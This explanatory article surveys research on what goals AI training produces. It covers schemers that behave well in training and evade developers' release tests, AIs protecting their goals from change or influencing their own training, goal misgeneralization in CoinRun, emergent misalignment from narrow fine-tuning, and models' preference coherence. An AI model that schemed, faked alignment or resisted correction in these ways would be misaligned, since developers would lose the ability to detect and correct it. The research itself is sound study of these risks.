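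The intended motivation may also start with an advantage that remains even though it earns less reward. Language models learn a lot about human behaviour before reinforcement learning begins, and developers often give them detailed descriptions of how they should behave. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would raise their reward, so training can't reinforce those tricks. They therefore treat reward as one important influence on motivations and don't expect training to inevitably produce the system with the highest possible reward.

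Developers also choose which trained models to release. They can expose a reward-seeker by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A schemer might refuse, because accepting would reduce its chances of release. If developers can't recognize schemers in other ways, such tests could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. But a schemer could also mistake a test for a real opportunity and give itself away.

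Readers of the post questioned how much the model can predict. One argued that the first dangerous systems will be far from earning the highest possible reward, so studying the implicit priors would be more useful. This reader also pointed to methods that teach an AI its character through written text. A defender of the model partly agreed, and added that the model can also describe such training. Another reader argued that speed matters only when slow reasoning lowers the reward, which would make speed part of selection. In reply, a defender accepted this for length penalties but noted that a transformer's depth limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, whatever the reward.

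A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why models that behave similarly in training may have different motives. A model may cheat on a coding task because it wants reward, because it wants to appear successful, because it is scheming, or because it has learned a habit that works on such tasks. The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests don't show which explanation is correct, even though a coherent desire for reward could lead to much more inventive behaviour in new situations than a narrow habit would.

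The follow-up also accepts the criticism that the original model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AI systems want. Systems that can remember, communicate and control their own learning may change their motivations after training, much as human culture has given people aims that natural selection alone doesn't explain.

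## Do goals become simpler as systems become more capable?

The simplicity argument for scheming concerns the goals that training produces, but goals might also change as a system becomes more capable and understands more of the world. In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument on the forum LessWrong that a system's goals would keep getting simpler until it pursued something no human would value. Ngo wrote it as a reconstruction of Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for inner misalignment, in which an AI learns the wrong goal even though its developers rewarded the right behaviour. He did not endorse the argument or claim that Yudkowsky would.

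The worthless goal comes from a thought experiment about a paperclip maximizer, an AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky says he meant an AI that had developed its own desire for tiny molecules that happened to be shaped like paperclips, not one that someone had told to make paperclips, as people often assume. He now calls such patterns squiggles. A squiggle maximizer would try to fill the universe with copies of one squiggle.

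### From compression to squiggles

Ngo's first premise is that more intelligent minds compress their representations, the internal descriptions they use to think about the world. He treats intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a photograph can remember "a cat" and a few details instead of every pixel, and a scientific law can replace a long list of measurements. An AI also has to represent its goals, so Ngo assumes whatever compresses its other representations will compress its goals too.

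The second premise is that the simplest goals resemble maximizing squiggles. Ngo expects simple goals to be decomposable, so that an AI can score many small parts separately and add up the results. It could count squiggles by dividing space into tiny boxes and checking each one. It couldn't measure justice this way, because justice depends on how people treat one another, and each box is too small to contain a person. Ngo also expects simple goals to have a broad scope. "Make as many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room, which has many edge cases. A region defined by physics, such as everywhere light from here could ever reach, is easier to state exactly. He calls these arguments very vague and speculative.

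The third premise is that AIs' goals will keep getting simpler until they reach this point. Training might prevent that by giving less reward to an AI that makes squiggles. But a scheming AI behaves well whatever its long-term goal, so its reward would hardly depend on that goal. Pressure towards simple representations could then make the goal simpler and worse without changing the AI's behaviour, even if the AI started out with good goals.

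But the same pressure could remove a schemer's goal if it goes unused in training. In an earlier post, *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo suggests that the system might then be motivated directly by human values instead. The argument for squiggles doesn't settle which of these would happen.

### Keeping the details

In a follow-up post, Ngo revised the first premise because heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. In theory, one could derive all of chemistry from the Standard Model, the basic theory of particle physics, but in practice it is very hard to derive most facts about everyday objects this way. People and language models therefore store a huge number of facts that they could, in principle, work out.

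Ngo gives the example of a park ranger who knows a great deal about the animals in the park and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger could now forget some of the facts and derive them again when needed, but remembering them is much more convenient. Instead, the theory is useful for connecting separate observations through categories such as altruism towards relatives, and for helping to predict how a newly arrived species will behave.

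Suppose the ranger knows 1,000 facts that take 100 bits each, and the theory takes 5,000 bits. If the theory lets the ranger describe each fact in 40 bits, the total could fall from 100,000 bits to 45,000. But if the ranger still keeps every fact in full for quick recall, the total rises to 105,000 bits.

Ngo therefore replaced "simpler" with "more systematic". Representations are systematic when they form a hierarchy in which the mind could derive the details from a few simple principles at the top. He compares this to a company with few competing power blocs, however many employees it has. He doesn't think anyone can yet justify the revised premise rigorously, but it is more believable than the original because it doesn't require a capable mind to throw away useful knowledge. It also supports a weaker conclusion. An AI might come to treat its many aims as special cases of a few simple ones,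 but its mind as a whole would not have to shrink as the Qβ RNA did.

### Which goals are simple for a capable mind?

Readers also questioned the link between compression and tiny patterns. One pointed out that the most compressed features in image classifiers, such as whether the picture contains a dog, are in the later layers and cover large parts of the image. If an AI's goals were built from features like these, it might care about large structures rather than molecules.

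Ngo replied that the representation of a dog should include everything needed to use the concept, such as fur, a mouth and barking. The reader answered that this confused two kinds of simplicity. A picture has a compressed representation if a few active features capture what matters about it, whereas a goal is simple if the whole calculation that scores the world is short. A network might need only one active feature to register a dog but millions of weights to compute that feature, so a compressed representation doesn't guarantee a simple goal.

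*Value systematization* gives another reason to doubt that squiggles are the simplest goal. Like Carlsmith, Ngo measures a goal's simplicity by the concepts an agent already has. Even a superintelligent AI would need concepts at many scales, for the same reason that the ranger keeps facts about animals. "Maximize power" might then be a fairly simple goal, and "maximize human flourishing" might not be much more complex. Squiggles may have a very short description in the language of physics, but the premise holds only if they are simpler in terms of the AI's own concepts, and nobody has shown that.

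### Does a shorter description change the goal?

The longest dispute in the comments was about whether compressing a goal changes what the agent wants. One reader imagined an AI that sees the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When it becomes smarter and learns the concept of an even number, its goal can be shortened to "pick an even number", but it still accepts the same five numbers. On this view, the AI's vocabulary has improved, but nothing has pushed it towards a different goal.

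This is right as long as the numbers stop at 10. If the AI later comes across a 12, it will fit the description "even" despite not being on the original list. Another reader made the more general point that compression preserves the structure of past data but constrains future cases much less. So a shorter description can change behaviour in new situations, provided the AI treats the description as its goal and not just as a summary of the old list.

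Ngo replied that some goals can't survive a new view of the world unchanged. Someone who believes that the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning that the earth is round, this person could keep the goal only by imagining a world in which the laws of physics are different and all the photographs from space are fake, which makes the goal very complicated. It is more natural to replace it with a goal that makes sense in the new view, such as going to the poles or into space, or extending the frontiers of exploration.

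A milder version of the problem affects concepts that turn out to be messy. A person who cares about "air" may think of it as a basic substance, then learn that it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. It is then unclear whether a gas with slightly different proportions counts as air, or whether the same mixture does at a very different pressure. Settling every such case with an arbitrary rule makes the goal complex, so Ngo expects a tendency to replace it with a simpler one, perhaps about gases in general.

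These examples show that learning can force an agent to reinterpret its goals, and that simplicity may influence which interpretation it chooses. They don't show that the results get steadily closer to squiggles, since going into space is no more like a squiggle than reaching the edge of the earth was. The reader who gave the example of even numbers accepted that a few parts of a goal might be lost when an agent reinterprets it, but expected the rest to stay nearly the same.

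That reader also appealed to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's (2012) claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Ngo answered that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. It is compatible with a strong tendency towards simple goals but is not evidence of one.

Comparisons between animals suggest that goals become more complex as capability increases. A dog is smarter than a single-celled paramecium and appears to have more complex goals, and human goals are more complex still. A smarter animal might represent any particular goal more compactly, but it also represents, and can want, things that a simpler animal can't represent at all. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand.

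The revised premise is compatible with some of this, because a larger set of goals might also be better organized. If so, more capable systems should have more consistent preferences, but *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that the coherence of language models' preferences did not correlate with their size. The comparison between animals is also rough, since evolution shaped each species for a different way of life. Still, that comparison counts against the simple claim that greater intelligence reduces the total content of an agent's goals.

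### How people simplify their values

Moral philosophy is the clearest case of intelligent beings deliberately simplifying their values. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes a process in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physicists coming to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity, and suggests "grokking values" as a summary.

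Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. To keep their theory simple, they accept some conclusions that most people find hard to believe. Deontologists, who judge actions by rules such as "don't kill", more often add exceptions. For example, they may say that one should pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but should not push a person onto the tracks to stop it. They may also say it makes no moral difference whether one acts with a lever or by hand. Reconciling these judgments requires further distinctions, which make the theory longer.

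Utilitarians also disagree about how far to simplify. Ngo describes three positions:

- **Objective lists.** Welfare consists of several different goods, each of which the theory has to specify.
- **Preferences.** Welfare consists of getting what one wants. This removes the list, but it counts pointless desires as much as sensible ones and still needs a definition of a preference.
- **Pleasure.** Only pleasure matters. Some supporters of this view would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

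Hedonium is close to a squiggle, except that many people see some value in pleasure. Ngo also claims that sympathy for hedonistic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying. Readers replied that the pure form of this view is rare among philosophers, and that the range of human intelligence is too narrow to support conclusions about much smarter minds. Ngo agreed that most people who hold the view aren't fully committed to it.

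The wider human evidence is mixed too. Ngo notes that people rarely try to derive their tastes in food from a general principle. A commenter suggested that the urge to systematize even morality may be found mainly among educated people in modern Western societies, who picked it up from science. If so, people can learn the urge from their culture, and intelligence doesn't automatically produce it.

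Simplifying values also differs from simplifying beliefs. Scientists balance the simplicity of a theory against how well it fits the data, whereas Ngo says that an agent balances the simplicity of its values against keeping the ones it already has, which he calls conservatism. False predictions make almost any goal harder to achieve, but giving up a value matters to an agent only as much as it cares about that value, so the evidence can't determine how much simplicity is worth. Two equally intelligent agents could learn the same facts and simplify their values to very different degrees.

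One critic of *Value systematization* questions why an agent would simplify its values at all. The critic imagines an agent that cares about X, Y and Z and discovers a simpler value, W, that roughly generates all three. The agent could use W to make quick decisions, but it would have no reason to stop caring about X, Y and Z, and would check from time to time that W still served them. The critic suspects that people who come to care about W instead have forgotten why they adopted it.

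Ngo replied that the original values often don't settle what to do. An agent that values both honesty and kindness needs a way to resolve conflicts between them, and it may not know exactly what counts as a lie. An agent that pursues its goals very hard will also run into cases that its old categories don't cover. This is a good reason to expect some systematizing. But the agent could settle a conflict by adding an exception or by weighing the two values case by case, so the need to settle it doesn't by itself favour a single simple value.

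Systematizing can also lead to good goals. In Ngo's examples, an AI that values obedience and human morality might combine them into doing what people would want under ideal conditions, while one that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might combine them into gaining power over the world. The resulting goal depends on which values the AI starts with, and both of these goals are far more complex than squiggles.

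### Does Yudkowsky expect simple goals?

Yudkowsky commented on Ngo's first post that what an AI wanted would have no value, even to someone with a very broad view of what is valuable. He considered it unimportant to his case whether squiggles were small and simple, and said an AI could want giant mechanical clocks instead.

He does think small objects are more likely than chance would suggest, but for a different reason from Ngo's. Many possible goals give a point for each object of some kind, so an AI can score more by making each one as small as the goal allows. With a tonne of nickel, it could make a million one-gram squiggles or a billion one-milligram squiggles. Making them smaller uses resources more efficiently, so this could happen even if the definition of a squiggle were extremely long. Another commenter added that an AI might have many motives, and if just one of them rewarded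 quantity, the AI could still make vast numbers of some microscopic object.

Ngo asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to care mainly about small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question and guessed about one in four, but added that this could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. One in four is odds of 1 to 3. If those odds could be a hundred times lower or higher, the probability could range from about 0.3% to 97%, so the guess rules out very little.

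Yudkowsky also said it wouldn't shock him if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones. Gradient descent might create internal preferences much faster than evolution and human learning do, and an AI might keep many of them after reflecting on what it wants. He considers the second much less likely than the first. Alternatively, an AI's first attempts to reflect on its goals might contain a lot of arbitrary detail that then becomes permanent.

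*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise predicts strange and tangled goals. It describes an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Bad predictions get in the way of baking, so the AI has a reason to fix them. When it examines its desire for giant cheesecakes, it finds only that the desire leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. Intelligence therefore doesn't correct goals the way it corrects beliefs, which makes it harder to assume, as Ngo does, that the two will simplify together.

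The supplement does describe one way reflection could remove values. An AI might begin with an impulse to be curious because exploring was useful in training. Once it can calculate which information is worth gathering, it no longer needs the impulse and may delete it, unless it has come to value curiosity for its own sake. Its goals would become simpler, but they would depend on which impulses it happened to be attached to. In *distributed vs centralized agents* (2026), Ngo acknowledges that Yudkowsky disagrees with his emphasis on compression.

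### Protecting old goals

The objection Ngo himself finds most compelling is that AIs may not want their goals to become simpler. Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, including keeping their goals unchanged. An AI that wants to help people can predict that it won't help anyone if it comes to want squiggles instead, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Ngo adds in *Value systematization* that early AIs may be even more conservative than people, because human brains face tighter limits on size and data and so have more need to simplify.

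An agent can't always keep a goal unchanged. In *Coalitional agency*, the last post in the 2024 series, Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven. If the believer stops believing in souls and heaven, they can drop the goal or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive. To keep the original goal, they would have to base every decision on what would be best if heaven existed after all.

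Ngo suggests viewing an agent's goals as members of a coalition that bargain with one another and with a general drive to systematize. An early goal can keep some influence as the agent gets smarter, much as an adult may still honour a childhood ambition, so agents that start with different goals would end up with different goals. An agent would become a squiggle maximizer only in the extreme case where the drive to systematize overpowers everything else. Ngo calls this picture speculative. It also assumes that an AI can influence how its goals change, for example by choosing its own training data, exploring selectively or persuading its developers to train it differently. Without such influence, gradient descent would change the AI's goals regardless of its preferences.

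Ngo's original third premise requires an unusual combination of abilities. The AI must understand its training well enough to scheme, so that reward no longer keeps its goal from changing. It must also either not notice that the same training is simplifying that goal or be unable to stop it. An AI that could stop the simplification would probably keep a goal closer to the one it started with.

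## What goals and habits have trained systems acquired in experiments?

Researchers can test some of these arguments by training a system and then changing its surroundings. The best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

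This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward was correct. The agent received it only for reaching the coin, but during training the coin was always at the end of the level.

### Why did the agent run past the coin?

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins collected can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it.

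When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in tests. In a set of 100,000 levels, that would be 2,000 in which running right could miss the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. This fits the earlier account of shortcuts, in which a simple rule is replaced once it makes enough mistakes.

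A preference for simple goals could explain why the agents learned to run right, since they could do that without recognizing a coin. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is consistent with the same preference because colour is simpler than shape to describe in pixel values.

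Other results fit this explanation less well. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were high near the wall at the end of the level, and adding a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. An actor heading for the place the critic valued most would have stopped there, but this one ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The two parts were trained on the same levels and the same reward, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right. There is therefore no single "simplest goal that fits the data", because what is simple depends on what each part has to compute.

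How often a proxy comes up also matters. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. "Collect keys" is no shorter a goal than "open chests", but Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned it because it gave them something to aim for more often than the reward did.

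Agents can also rely on a proxy despite evidence against it in training. Agents trained in mazes that always had cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. When the cheese was instead placed at random within a region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

These experiments identify goals only from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the output of a fixed rule. In a small grid world, their method gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to an agent that went competently to the wrong square, and 6.7% to one that had memorized a single route. But they didn't look for a search process inside the CoinRun agent, and "run right" could equally be a habit. Telling the two apart would require a level where the agent must take a long detour to the left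 to reach the right-hand end.

### Why does bad behaviour spread?

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. By then the model has already learned a great deal about human behaviour, which makes a different kind of misgeneralization possible. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that contained code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

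This spread is called emergent misalignment. It did not happen when Betley and others used secure code, or when they used insecure code presented as educational. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause it, and the apparent reason for writing the code seems to have mattered.

The models learned something broader than "write insecure code," even though that rule would have fitted the training examples. One possible explanation is that the broader rule is simpler. "Give bad answers" doesn't require a model to distinguish code from other topics, as "give bad answers only about code" would.

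Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tested this by building and comparing both kinds of model. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The resulting model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Researchers found it difficult to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. They mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when one-sixth of the mix was bad advice. Cutting that share to one-twelfth eliminated the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

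Researchers trained a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more broadly by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The penalty used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The researchers then compared the two solutions in three ways:

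- **Efficiency.** They scaled the fine-tuning changes up and down and measured the loss on the medical examples at each size. An efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change to the model.
- **Stability under noise.** They mixed random changes into the fine-tuned weights and measured how quickly the loss rose.
- **Stability under training.** They removed the penalty from the narrow model and continued to train it on the medical examples.

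| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on the medical examples | Lower | Higher |
| Size of change at that loss | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Effect of noise | Loss rises more slowly | Loss rises faster |
| Further training without the penalty | Not tested | Becomes generally misaligned |

They repeated the comparison with three kinds of change to the model. The smallest was a single vector added to its internal activity. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights, and its rank limits how many independent directions the fine-tuning can use. The results supported the same conclusion in all three cases.

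This is the most direct evidence so far that training can favor a broad disposition over a narrow one. Something similar happens in grokking, where weight decay favors the circuit that gets the same result with smaller weights, but here the efficient solution is a disposition that developers don't want.

The general solution also fits the medical examples better, which is surprising because the narrow one should in principle be able to match it. A reader of the post suggested that the narrow model does worse because it has to judge whether each question is medical, and it sometimes gets this wrong. A question about jaw pain, for example, could be medical or dental. Suppose the general model always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 80%. The narrow model gives it 90% when it recognizes the question as medical, which happens 95% of the time, and 1% otherwise. The narrow model's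 average probability is higher, at about 86%. But its loss is also higher, at about 0.48 bits per answer compared with 0.32 for the general model, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Soligo and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

Another reader objected that the researchers trained the narrow model with an extra penalty, so we should expect it to fit the medical examples less well. The reversion test partly answers this, because after the researchers removed the penalty, further training could have improved the narrow solution, but the model moved to the general one instead.

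The examples may also have favoured a general solution. GPT-4o wrote them in response to a prompt that asked for subtle misalignment, so a short description of a character could account for most of the data. None of this explains why bad medical advice and praise for dictators are so closely linked inside the model. Some readers suggested that the link comes from pretraining text, in which a character who does one kind of harm often does others.

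Later work shows that the preference for the broad solution has limits. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. In the model with 32 billion weights, broad misalignment fell as the rank rose, while the rate of insecure code increased. The paper suggests that a low-rank adapter is too small for training to build a circuit for insecure code, so training uses a "misaligned persona" already in the model, whereas a higher-rank adapter has enough room for the narrow skill. The low-rank effect did not appear in smaller models.

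*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 schedules for the size of the training steps, and none made the model better behaved in general while fitting the training data at least as well. The measured rates of misalignment need some caution, however, because *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that the standard test gives substantially different results when its prompts are longer. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that misalignment appears more readily when the test prompts are structured like the training prompts, so it spreads broadly but unevenly.

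All these studies count bad answers, so they measure a habit. A model can give harmful advice on many subjects without pursuing a goal.

### Staying close to the starting model

The general solution was efficient because it used something the model already had. After pretraining, the simplest solution may therefore be the one that needs the smallest change, even if specifying it from scratch would take a long description.

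Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. They trained a small language model on maths, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods could learn the new tasks, but reinforcement learning preserved much more of the models' earlier abilities, even though the reward depended only on success and included no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

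The explanation is that reinforcement learning works with the model's own answers, so it can't easily reinforce one that the model almost never gives. One of their smaller experiments shows how this works. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit that is even if the picture is even, or odd if it is odd. Suppose that, before this training, the network responds to a picture of a 4 with "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% of the time and "9" 20% of the time. There are many ways to become perfect:

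- Reinforcement learning drops the "9" and keeps the other two answers in proportion, which gives 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". The KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is 0.32 bits.
- Supervised training might use "8" as the label for every even digit. The network then always answers "8", and the divergence is 2.32 bits.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, for a simplified class of models and a reward that is either 0 or 1, a basic form of reinforcement learning reaches the perfect solution closest to the starting point in KL divergence, the measure used in the example.

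Divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model forgot, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58% in the digit experiment. When the researchers chose supervised labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, models forgot even less after supervised training than after reinforcement learning, so the divergence mattered more than the training method.

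They also found that reinforcement learning has this advantage because it trains the model on its own answers, not because it uses wrong answers as well as right ones. A version that ignored the wrong answers stayed just as close to the starting model, while a supervised method that used wrong answers from another model did not.

The study measures changes in behaviour and the loss of old skills, not goals, and the researchers don't know whether the pattern holds in the largest models. If it does, it matters for the simplicity argument for scheming, which assumes that training can produce almost any short goal. A goal that never came up in pretraining might be very short but far from anything the model already does. Reinforcement learning would be more likely to strengthen motivations that already influence the model's answers, whether good or bad. A good motivation could still be lost if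 a flawed reward gave other behaviour a higher score, because training favours staying close to the original model only among solutions that succeed equally well.

A "small change" can mean a small change to a model's weights or to its behaviour. Soligo and colleagues report that their general solution usually needed a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one, but its answers had about twice the KL divergence from the original model's, even on medical questions. This doesn't contradict Shenfeld's results, because Soligo and colleagues used supervised training, which has no built-in tendency to keep behaviour close to the original model's. But it does mean that we can't predict which disposition a model will learn just from which one is closest to its existing behaviour.

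### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

If a language model has goals of its own, its choices should be consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the events in both orders to estimate how often a model would choose each one.

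They then looked for a set of values that could account for the choices. Each event x gets an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average value of 2, y has an average value of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

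This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the values from the models' internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models.

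Consistent preferences need not be simple. The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, and the formula summarizes all the choices with only 1,000 numbers, but the 500 average values among those numbers could still be arbitrary. A model with hundreds of unrelated likes and dislikes would pass these tests as easily as one that cared only about paperclips. The results therefore support the idea that goals become more consistent with scale, but not that they become simpler.

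Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured stated preferences. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time. Answering such questions is a little closer to behaviour, but a model could easily tell that they were hypothetical.

Larger models also gave lower values to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. This resembles the wish to protect existing goals, which Ngo expects will limit simplification. The researchers say this result doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

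The details of the ranking depend on the wording of the question. The most widely reported result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic reran a similar experiment about religion, in which GPT-4o seemed to value one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christian lives. When the critic stated in the question that the people in the other option would die, the ratio fell to 1.4. The paper's first author replied that the new wording described different events, and agreed that the models have no single set of values for every context.

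Forcing a choice can also make indifference look like a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended when stating their preferences, and they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Mazeika's method partly allows for indifference by swapping the order of the options, so that a model that always answers "A" ends up with a 50% preference. But it can't show how many of the remaining preferences a model would have expressed if it could have declined.

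*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirmed the original finding in seven newer models, whose fitted values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. It then tested whether these preferences influenced behaviour and reported a gap between the two. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) argues for studying models' choices between real tasks, and cites another study that found only moderate consistency in such choices. The earlier result from *Incoherent Values?* is also evidence against a steady rise in consistency with scale.

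### Are their mistakes consistent?

A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this is true by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the correct answer is 10, a model that answers 12 every time has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

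The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers per question and adapted the formula to each type of answer.

Error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent. Averaging several answers reduced the variance. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

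Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias and variance both fell as the transformers got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

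RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" Paper Overstates Its Case*, objected that consistency stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. Error-incoherence is also the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes much more reliable, and a highly capable system that almost never makes a mistake could still have a high value. For example, if squared bias falls from 40 to 1 and variance falls from 10 to 4, total error falls from 50 to 5, but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%.

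The researchers agreed that "incoherence" was a confusing name and that they had overstated some implications, and they revised their blog post. One defended the main conclusion, arguing that with a high share of variance, a model's unintended behaviour would still be unlikely to serve the same goal each time.

The link with reasoning length may have other explanations. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* points out that a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the pattern would come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and would need different remedies.

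These findings conflict less with Mazeika's than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many answers to find a model's typical ranking, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model could have a stable average preference and still choose differently from one attempt to the next. The tasks also differed, since most of Hägele's questions had correct answers and tested ability more than motivation.

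Error-incoherence can be high even when a model has learned a broad disposition to behave badly. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a misaligned answer to each general question 40% of the time, which was the average rate in Soligo's experiment. If we score a misaligned answer as 1 and a good one as 0, the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, so 60% of the error counts as incoherent. The CoinRun agent's error would be almost all bias, because it ran to the right nearly every time. A schemer that behaved well throughout the test would show no error.
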